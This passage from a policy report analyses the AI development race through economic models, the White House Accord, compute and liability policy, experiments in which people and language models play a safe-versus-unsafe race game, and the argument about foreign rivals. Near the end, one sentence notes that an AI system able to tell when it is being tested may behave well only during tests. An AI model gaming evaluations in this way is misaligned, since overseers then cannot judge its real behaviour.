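The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so a lab that speeds up avoids more exposure, and waiting is worth less. If κ stays at 0.075 and a full-speed takeoff lasts nine months, the labs put everything except safety spending into research and finish in seven months.

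The labs in Gan's model cannot respond to a rival that speeds up, because each chooses one research share for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, and under some conditions they pace themselves without any rule. Gan's model may therefore exaggerate the effect of a rule. Its labs also get no value from serving customers during the takeoff period, so nothing stops them from cutting off customers entirely to go faster, which a company that needed revenue to pay for its chips could not do.

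### When only one lab holds back

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs limits its research and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if all three had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
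| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, a lab that restrains itself alone reduces risk by less than a third as much as a common rule would. Its rivals slow down, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but only a little.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. With a smaller prize, they might speed up instead. The threshold is zero with two labs, so any prize is large enough. It is 3 with three labs, which is exactly Gan's baseline value, and 8 with four. Safety levels can therefore be strategic complements in a race between two labs and strategic substitutes in a race with more labs and the same prize.

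A promise by all three labs to keep to 0.06% would not hold in this model without enforcement. At that speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 points, but a lab that could break the promise would keep waiting only if the month were worth at least 8.3 points.

### More safety research and open publication

A rule could require more safety research without regulating speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule on speed with the same safety spending would lower that chance to 4.1%.

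The labs respond to better protection by going faster, like the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that build sooner when the technology becomes safer. They also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. With a 25% higher yield from that research, the chance of disaster would be 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but it is 66% because they speed up.

Complete openness is the other policy that slows Gan's labs to the speed of a common rule. If every lab publishes its findings about capability immediately, all of them work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead, which removes the contest. A lab that does more research also brings forward every other lab's arrival and increases the danger they all share. When it decides how much to contribute, it therefore weighs the full hazard against discounting, the same trade-off that sets the speed under a common rule.

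Real publication would fall short of this. If labs publish after a delay, the first to make a discovery has a head start until then. Labs could also keep their best research private. Foreign competitors and people who wanted to misuse the research could read whatever was published. Gan's model leaves out misuse because disaster in the model is a failure of control.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company commits to four layers of protection:

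1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties, although it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing models. The accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

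Supporters see an advantage in acting without waiting for legislation. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In a post reproduced in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

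Gan's model provides some support for the supporters' position. If audits led every company to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall by 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 18-point fall if one lab almost stopped its research. But the accord does not require a particular level of safety spending, and a fivefold increase would be very large.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed as before. This conclusion follows almost directly from how the model works, since the labs' speed in it depends only on incentives that the accord does not change. The model does not represent audits themselves, so it cannot show whether they would catch a dangerous system before release.

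Gan's model also excludes an effect that Fudenberg and Koh consider possible. Outside evaluators could make pacing easier by revealing a company's progress to its rivals. Under the accord, however, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the company does not have to publish the results.

The government has since agreed on dates with the signatories. After meeting them on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027, they committed to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have a board committee review compliance. None of the reported milestones concerns speed. A separate federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks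 and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Limits on resources and the number of firms

A government could also limit the money or chips available to each developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. They also find that the effect on the risk of disaster once AGI arrives reverses above the critical number of firms, where firms expect AGI to leave them worse off.

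A small example, not from their paper, suggests why. Each of n firms has resources R a year. AGI arrives at a rate equal to the firms' total spending on speed, and the probability that the winner's system is safe equals the share of resources the winner spends on safety. A safe system is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is a loss of 0.5 for every firm, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. With these values, the critical number is four.

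| Number of firms | Chance of disaster with R = 0.1 | Chance of disaster with R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 27% |
| 4 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 36% | 37% |

With two firms, AGI is worth having, so both sacrifice some safety to get it sooner. If they have more resources, it arrives soon anyway, so they have less reason to sacrifice safety. With eight firms, each would prefer AGI to come later, so they limit their spending on speed. More resources weaken this restraint because AGI will come soon whatever any one firm does. A limit on chips would therefore delay AGI in both cases, but it would make the eventual system safer only with eight firms.

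The example also shows that adding a cautious public developer can make the race safer. With R = 1, adding a third ordinary firm to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 27% to 31%. Adding a public developer that spends 90% of its resources on safety lowers the chance from 27% to 25%, even though the two private firms become slightly less careful. The risk falls because the public developer sometimes wins, and its system is much safer than theirs.

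Fewer labs are also safer in Gan's model. When labs race, the chance of disaster is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the risk rises because more labs split a fixed amount of computing power, whereas in Gan's each lab keeps its own computing power as others join.

### The price of computing power

Governments could tax or subsidize computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies both policies in a race where developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A system's performance is proportional to X_p^β, where X_p is the computing power spent on it. The developer's odds of not causing a disaster are proportional to X_s^α/p^θ, where X_s is the computing power spent on safety and p is performance. A high θ means more capable systems are much harder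 to make safe.

A developer that doubles its spending on both safety and capability multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − βθ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, the odds fall by 16% because safety research does not keep up with capability. With θ = 0.5, they rise by 19%. Solving the model numerically for two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

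Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that performance follows a power law in computing power, but there is much less research on safety, and they do not estimate θ. A tax on chips could therefore raise or lower safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect depends instead on the number of firms.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as a government wants, because that developer can then afford both to win and to be careful. The effect of a smaller subsidy depends on which developer receives it. When capability makes safety much harder, Jensen and colleagues find that it is usually better to subsidise the more productive developer, since helping the one behind would narrow the gap and intensify the race. Subsidising a developer that believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do also usually helps, but if it is only somewhat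 more cautious, the subsidy often reduces safety.

### Liability and the advantage of releasing first

*AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), examines how competition affects when firms release AI systems that may be unsafe. In its model, each of two firms can release a system immediately or test it and decide a period later whether to release it. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the later market if both systems turn out to be safe.

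Suppose that testing always detects an unsafe system, and that two firms' systems have a 60% chance of both being unsafe and are otherwise both safe. A safe system earns a profit of 1 a period, and an unsafe one brings a liability of 1. Releasing without testing then has an expected loss of 0.2, which the firms share equally if they both do it. If the first firm to release gets 90% of the later market instead of half, going first is worth 0.16, which is the 40% chance that the system is safe times the extra 40% of the market. Each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, but would release early if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release early a race driven by fear of missing out.

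At a 55% chance of being unsafe, the loss falls to 0.1 and the advantage rises to 0.18. Each firm then releases early whatever it expects the other to do, although both would earn more if both waited. Similar technology makes a race more likely, because if the systems failed independently, the chance that both were safe would be lower, so going first would be worth less.

Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability first, so that a firm's share of the harm from an unsafe system equals its share of the benefit from a safe one. If society gains three times as much from a safe system as the firm does, the firm should pay for a third of the harm from an unsafe one. This corrects the firms' joint incentive but does not remove each firm's reason to go first. To reduce that incentive, they suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wider access to computing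 power for academic researchers. They think direct, risk-based regulation, such as the EU AI Act, may be necessary where these measures are not enough.

When tests are less reliable, the firms may wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release. A compulsory delay would then reduce their joint profits, although it could still benefit society if the possible harm were very large. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, so their model fits defective products better than irreversible disasters. The model also leaves out how much the firms invest in safety.

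### Do common rules protect incumbents?

A rule that applies equally to every developer can still favour those already ahead. Suppose one of the two developers in the first example has a head start worth 20 percentage points in its chance of winning. Without a rule, it chooses a safety level of 0.57 and the other developer chooses 0.43.

| | Chance of winning (in front, behind) | Payoffs (in front, behind) | Chance of disaster |
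|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 57%, 43% | 0.321, 0.188 | 49% |
| Both must choose at least 0.75 | 70%, 30% | 0.525, 0.225 | 25% |

Both developers gain, but the one in front gains more than five times as much, because its rival can no longer catch up by taking risks. If audits and paperwork also lower each developer's payoff by 0.05, the one behind gets only 0.175 and would be better off without the rule. If its rival's head start were 40 points, the rule would leave it slightly worse off even without that reduction. The objection is therefore reasonable, though in both cases the rule makes disaster much less likely.

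Several of these models suggest that protecting incumbents would itself improve safety, because a race with fewer or less equal competitors is less intense, but they do not show that it would be good overall. Gan's model has no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show what people would lose if a few companies dominated the market. Gan suggests that competition law should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting the first kind would be harmless. The regular meetings under the White House Accord may already raise antitrust concerns.

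A rule that protects incumbents could also make the race more dangerous before the rule takes effect, because companies would rush to be ahead by that date. In Gan's model, if the prize grew from half to three-quarters of what the labs stand to gain and κ stayed the same, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 95%, and the chance of disaster would rise from 75% to 81%. A government that announced a common rule long in advance might therefore need a temporary limit on speed until the rule took effect.

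## Penalties and voluntary agreements, in models and experiments

A government that cannot set the pace of AI development directly can still penalise developers that cut corners on safety. In one family of models, penalising every risky developer can leave developers worse off than no penalty, because it deters them from moving fast even when the speed is worth the risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built the first of these models in *To regulate or not*. In it, developers copy peers that have done well rather than planning ahead.

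### A race between imitators

Two developers race over several rounds, and each chooses in every round whether to work safely or unsafely. A safe developer advances one step and pays a safety cost. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and advances v steps, where v is greater than 1. The two share each round's income in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of losing everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk.

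Many pairs of developers play this game. Occasionally, a developer compares its earnings with another's, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other has earned. The model therefore predicts which strategy spreads, which can differ from the strategy developers would choose by working out their best responses.

In the main example, v is 1.5, the safety cost is 1, each round brings an income of 4, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish. The model's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

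| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 152.4(1 − p) | 77(1 − p) |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above about a third. But safety spreads by imitation only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones in a population split evenly between them, which requires p to be above about 78%. When the prize is large, these thresholds are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v).

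| Risk from always being unsafe (p) | What pays developers more if all do it | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

There is a case for making developers safer only in the middle range of risk. At a risk of 10%, two unsafe developers each earn 69 a round and two safe ones each earn 51, so a rule that made everyone safe would cut their earnings by about a quarter.

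Han and colleagues use "social welfare" to mean the average earnings of developers alone. If outsiders also lost nine times as much as the developer in every setback, the same formulas would put the lower boundary at about 3% instead of about 33%, and risk-taking would seldom be socially better. The value of speed also depends on how the model measures payoffs. Because it averages them over the length of the race, a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts for 50% more.

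The middle range grows when more than two developers race, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that beats all the safe ones to the prize.

### How the length of the race resembles patience

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, assume that the race continues after each round with a fixed probability, here called q. The race then lasts 1/(1 − q) rounds on average. For income earned during the race, q acts as the discount factor δ, as in any repeated game that may end after each round.

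With q = 0.99, the race lasts 100 rounds on average, and two safe developers each earn 100 from those rounds and 5,000 from the prize. With q = 0.9999, the race lasts 10,000 rounds on average, and each earns 10,000 from the rounds, twice their share of the prize. Raising q therefore acts like greater patience for income from the rounds, but not for the prize, which the winner gets in full whenever the race ends.

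The length of the race also determines whether retaliation works. Some developers in the 2019 model start by developing safely and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, copying does not help, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it. In a very long race, the prize hardly matters, and copying protects a careful developer from losing income round after round.

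Han and colleagues find that long races can be too safe. If nobody detects unsafe work, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones up to a disaster risk of 50%, but the copying strategy spreads against constant unsafe work once the risk exceeds 25%. They suggest that policy should encourage risk-taking between 25% and 50%, for example by monitoring less. That advice depends on the payoff formulas, which assign no disaster risk to a developer that copies an unsafe rival. If the copier bore the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 50%, leaving no range in which policy should encourage risk-taking.

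### When penalties slow useful work

The 2020 model adds developers that are always safe and punish any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Punishment slows down both the rival and the punisher. A developer might punish a rival by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate.

Suppose the penalty cuts the unsafe developer's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher by only 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, the punisher soon overtakes its rival and wins the prize. Unsafe development then becomes less common even where the risk is low and developers would earn more by taking it. Han and colleagues call this *over-regulation*. If punishing slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops altogether and the unsafe developer still wins, only more slowly. Under the model's payoffs, punishers then prevail only when the risk is above about 62%, so development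 remains unsafe across much of the middle range of risk.

An outside regulator that slows every unsafe developer also causes over-regulation. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and apply penalties only in the middle range. It may learn a new technology's risk only after many people depend on the technology, when it is harder to control.

Rewards can avoid this problem. Safe developers can reward other safe developers by helping them move faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. In several of the scenarios Han and colleagues study, this help speeds up development without making it less safe or suppressing useful risk-taking.

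### Penalties only for those that signed

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose another way round the regulator's ignorance. Before a race starts, each developer can offer to sign an agreement to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only a signer that breaks it faces a penalty. A developer that openly refuses can work as it likes. The model has five strategies:

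| Strategy | Signs? | Under an agreement | Without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe, and slows a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| Safe signer | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | – | Safe |
| Open racer | No | – | Unsafe |

In the simulations, open racers dominate at low risk, punishers in the lower part of the middle range, and safe outsiders at high risk. Developers therefore take risks roughly where they should according to the model.

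A punisher won't work safely alone, so when it meets an open racer, both are unsafe and earn the same. Which strategy spreads therefore depends on how each does against its own kind. Two punishers sign, work safely and earn 51 a round, while two open racers earn 77(1 − p), where p is the risk. Punishers earn more, and so spread, when the risk is above about 34%. No regulator has to calculate this threshold, because developers decide which strategy to copy based on their own results.

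An agreement also reveals a rival's intentions before the first round. In a short race, a developer that responds only after seeing a rival make an unsafe move has already lost.

The remedy works less well when signing takes a lot from a signer's payoff or punishing slows the punisher a lot. Han and colleagues include a deduction for signing but do not say how large it can get. By the payoffs above, if each signer lost 5 a round while an agreement was in force, the risk at which punishers displace open racers would rise from 34% to 40%. If each lost 10 a round, it would rise to 47%. If punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, cheats return, but the agreement still reduces unsafe work in the middle range without ending it.

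Developers who sign and act safely but leave punishment to others are a further weakness, because they benefit from the others' willingness to punish without sharing the burden. Having an institution punish violators avoids this problem, and Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside body slows developers who break the agreement. They suggest that ordinary legal contracts could enforce such agreements. Anthropic's former pledge to pause carried no such penalty for breaking it.

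### Do a few large firms behave like imitators?

Imitation is a natural assumption for a large population of small players that repeat the same game. Frontier AI has a few large developers, which study their rivals closely and may run the decisive race only once. If they work out their best responses instead of imitating each other, the first model's results change.

Against a safe rival, safety is the better choice when 51 > 152.4(1 − p), or when the risk p is above about 67%. Between 67% and 78%, deliberate firms that trusted each other could both stay safe, although imitators would end up working unsafely. Above 78%, imitators become safe, but two deliberate firms could both keep racing, at almost any risk, if each expected the other to race. From about 34% to 67%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and imitation and foresight both predict unsafe work.

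Foresight makes the voluntary agreement stronger. Even when punishment is expensive, a firm that cheats a known punisher earns only about 54(1 − p) a round, compared with 51 for keeping the agreement, so it does worse by cheating whenever the risk, p, is above about 6%. Among firms that imitate others rather than look ahead, cheats can still become established by exploiting signers that never punish.

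A more serious difficulty is that the model's imitators learn from other developers' setbacks. A setback ruins only the developer that caused it, and the others carry on with a better idea of what works. This fits product failures and scandals, but not a disaster that ruins every developer at once, because none would be left to learn from it.

### People in the same race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the race into an online game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 completed the game. Each participant received £2 for about 20 minutes' work, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

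Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose "safe", which moved them forward one step, or "unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After each round they saw each other's choices and positions. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

A winner could still lose everything earned in the race. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk, so a participant who expected to lose had nothing to fear from being unsafe.

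An average race lasts nine rounds. If participants could choose only to be always safe or always unsafe, their expected earnings in units would be as follows, where p is the maximum risk:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 51.5%, and mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when it is at most 92.1%. Theory therefore predicts unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, while both outcomes are possible at 60% and 90%.

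These thresholds no longer describe the equilibria when players can switch between safe and unsafe choices during the race. Against a rival that is always safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that round carries a 10% chance of losing everything, and the expected payoff is about 99 units instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always being safe is never an equilibrium once they add two strategies that copy the rival's last move. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is for players to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

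From the second round onwards, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Many participants took risks that greatly reduced their expected earnings. At 90%, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 14p each, while two who were always safe could expect £1.18 each.

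The higher rate at 10% is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

### How much does falling behind matter?

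The clearest pattern in the experiment was that people responded to their rival's last move. For a participant in an average position who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. A separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict how people played.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the odds of a participant making an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first choice. When the participant had just played unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, towards more unsafe play by those in front. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed.

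None of these associations shows that one move caused the next, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race. An experiment could test the effect of position by giving randomly chosen participants a head start.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Each model controlled both companies in 30 races, ten at each level of maximum risk. The table compares their choices in the first five rounds with those of the human participants.

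| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. A clustering program sorted the sequences of moves and positions into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three mostly safe patterns. Almost all of the two Claude models' play fell into two patterns that began with a safe round on each side.

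The models also differed in what they responded to. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafely in almost every round at the lowest maximum risk and in almost none at the highest, whereas people's choices varied much less with risk. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level. When Pham and colleagues used the state of the race to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano.

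Changing the instructions could have a larger effect than all of this. Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. The unsafe rate therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

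It is also unclear how well the seven models in the table understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time.

Adding competitors did not consistently raise or lower the share of unsafe choices. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its choices, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, so small differences mean little.

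### What small stakes can show about firms

Games like these can test whether people behave as a theory predicts when they face exactly the incentives it describes. In the human experiment, raising the maximum private risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference to how carefully people played, which casts doubt on the idea that a higher private risk is enough to make competitors careful. The experiment also gives some support to models in which developers respond to each other's moves.

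The percentages do not apply to companies. A participant who could lose a £2 prize after 20 minutes has little reason to think hard, while an AI company can spend months on a decision and answers to a board, investors and regulators. The game also leaves out the harm to others that a common rule is meant to reduce. A setback hurts only the winner who took the risk, so the experiment does not test whether people would be more careful if a setback could also ruin their rival or outsiders.

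Neither experiment varied how patient the players were or who moved first. The chance of the game ending was 20% in every group, and both players chose simultaneously. Outside AI, Dal Bó varied the chance of another round in prisoner's dilemmas, and Huck and colleagues let participants choose when to commit to a production quantity, but neither game included a race or a disaster.

The same online game could test both. Cutting the chance that the race ends from 20% to 5% would lengthen the average race from 9 rounds to 24, but would raise the threshold for mutual safety only from 0.515 to 0.53. If people then played much more safely, it would probably be because they had more future rounds in which to reward or punish each other.

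An experiment could test commitment by having one participant choose first, in view of the other, and holding them to that choice for the whole race. If the second participant must also be either safe or unsafe throughout, then at a maximum risk of 60% they would earn 59 units by answering safety with safety and 48.6 by being unsafe, so the first should commit to safety. At a maximum risk of 10%, the second would earn 109 units by being unsafe, so the first should not commit to safety. If the second could change course during the race, they could easily exploit a commitment to be safe in every round, even at 60%, and the first would do better to commit to copying the second's last move.

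## Rules that some developers escape

A government can regulate only the developers in its jurisdiction. The most common argument against AI regulation is that a national rule slows a country's own developers and lets a less careful foreign rival win the race. Rules that exempt small developers face the same objection. Whether the argument holds depends on how the exempt rival responds, how careful it is and how strict the rule is.

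### When the rival responds and when it does not

In the two-developer example, a law that required complete safety of only one developer would work like a voluntary commitment to complete safety. If the other developer responded in its own interest, the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 50% to 81%. The bound developer would earn no less than before and the other would earn more than twice as much, so the law would favour the unbound developer, as critics say.

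Now suppose the rival keeps a safety level of 0.3 whatever happens, perhaps because its government has ordered it to hurry. Without a law, the other developer would choose 0.4, and the chance of a safe outcome would be 34%. If a law holds that developer to a safety level s of up to 0.8, the chance becomes

(0.8 − s) · s + (0.2 + s) · 0.3.

The first term is the chance that the bound developer wins with a safe system, and the second is the chance that its rival does. The total peaks at 36.25% when s = 0.55. Any standard above 0.7 makes the race more dangerous than it would be with no law. At 0.8 or above, the bound developer always loses, so the chance of a safe outcome is the 30% chance that the rival's system is safe.

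If a rival's safety level is fixed at k, the most useful standard is 1/4 + k, and standards above 1/4 + 3k/2 do harm.

| Rival's fixed safety level | Most useful standard | Standards that do harm | Chance of a safe outcome: no law | With the most useful standard | With complete safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | Above 0.40 | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | Above 0.70 | 34% | 36% | 30% |
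| 0.5 | 0.75 | None | 50% | 56% | 50% |

The argument from foreign rivals is therefore strongest when the rival is reckless and ignores what others do. But a rival that is merely careless may still respond. For example, a rival might underestimate every risk of disaster by about 23% and otherwise act in its own interest. Its safety level would start at 0.3 and the other developer's at 0.4, as before, but it would raise its safety when the other developer slowed down.

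| Standard on one developer | Chance of a safe outcome if the rival stays at 0.3 | If the rival responds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 34% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 30% | 64% |

If the law requires complete safety, the rival only has to raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.34 for the chance of a safe outcome to be the same as without the law. A rival could also respond by speeding up, as some of the labs in Gan's model would if the prize were small. If a standard of 0.55 led the rival to cut its safety from 0.3 to 0.2, the chance of a safe outcome would fall to 25%.

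These figures treat a safe victory as equally good whoever wins. If a government placed no value on a foreign victory and the rival stayed at 0.3, it would want no standard above the 0.4 that its own developer would choose anyway. If the rival instead responded as in the last column, that government would still want a standard of 0.6, because that would raise its own developer's chance of a safe victory from 16% to 18%.

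### The case for protecting a lead

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues quote it as saying that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in reaching superintelligence.

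The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, takes a similar view. He told CNBC in November that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the argument into three conditions. First, a rule has to slow American developers, which it won't do if they already do what it requires. Second, the slowdown has to be one-sided. The post's author thinks China is very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily, but Chinese developers also benefit from American research, so they could slow down too. Third, losing ground to China has to be harmful. The author believes leading American labs are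 much safer than leading Chinese ones, and treats this as more important than which country controls the technology.

The author tentatively concludes that the United States should avoid slowing its leading labs much. Evidence that foreign labs are further behind, or that American labs are less safe by comparison, would change the author's mind.

In November, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, and they had ordered few. But Bessent speaks for the administration that restricts those sales, and he was describing chips, not AI models. The gap between models could be much smaller, because Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad, read published research and download models that others release. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department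 tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely.

In the two-developer example, regulation is safer when the developer bound by it has a large lead. Against a rival fixed at 0.3, standards do harm only above 0.7 if the bound developer has no head start. That threshold rises to 0.8 if a head start adds 20 percentage points to the developer's chance of winning, and to 0.9 if it adds 40. A government that believes its developers are far ahead therefore has less reason to fear that a rule will let a rival win.

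The post lists as an open question whether using up a lead now would leave less time for caution later, when systems may be more dangerous. But a country that saves its lead may still lose it. One commenter on the post expects China to steal advanced American AI, and another notes that some American labs already publish their research and share their models.

### Rules that cost little speed

Many rules hardly slow any developer. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* recommends that governments clarify who is liable for harm, support safety features in hardware, and require developers to report incidents and large training runs. It also favours measures that would slow foreign developers more than American ones, such as export controls, stronger security against theft, and limits on publishing research or releasing models.

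Limits on foreign developers can work alongside a safety standard. If export controls created the 20-point head start, they would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 34% to 40% without a standard, and adding a standard of 0.65 would raise it to 42%. This assumes the controls do not lead the rival to cut its safety to catch up. The controls could also make the rival less willing to join an agreement.

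A government can apply a rule to foreign developers by covering every system sold in its market. This binds developers that need those customers, but it does not cover systems that foreign governments use themselves. Developers might also move abroad to escape a rule. One commenter on the post doubts that this would be easy, because only some places suit very large data centres. The commenter also thinks Canada might adopt American rules if the United States pressed for them. The gap left by a size threshold is easier to close than the gap left by a border, because the government can lower the threshold if small developers begin to catch up.

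Weak rules have advantages besides their low cost. Incident reports and protection for employees who expose dangerous practices can help legislators and the public learn what is going wrong. Reports of training runs let a government identify which developers a stricter law would need to cover. Even a standard that the leading labs already meet would bind less careful domestic developers and stop the leaders from becoming less safe.

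People who want stricter rules reply that weak ones cannot prevent a disaster by themselves and may make legislators less willing to do more. Legislators who have passed a reporting law may feel they have dealt with the problem. Supporters of weak rules hope that small steps will make larger ones easier. Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to accept a larger one, with mixed results. Mandatory testing also has a technical limit, since an AI system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

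In the example, whether a weak rule is preferable depends on how the rival behaves. A standard of 0.55 is best if the rival always stays at 0.3, but requiring complete safety is much better if the rival responds. A government that doesn't know which rival it faces could start with a modest standard and raise it if the rival slows down.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

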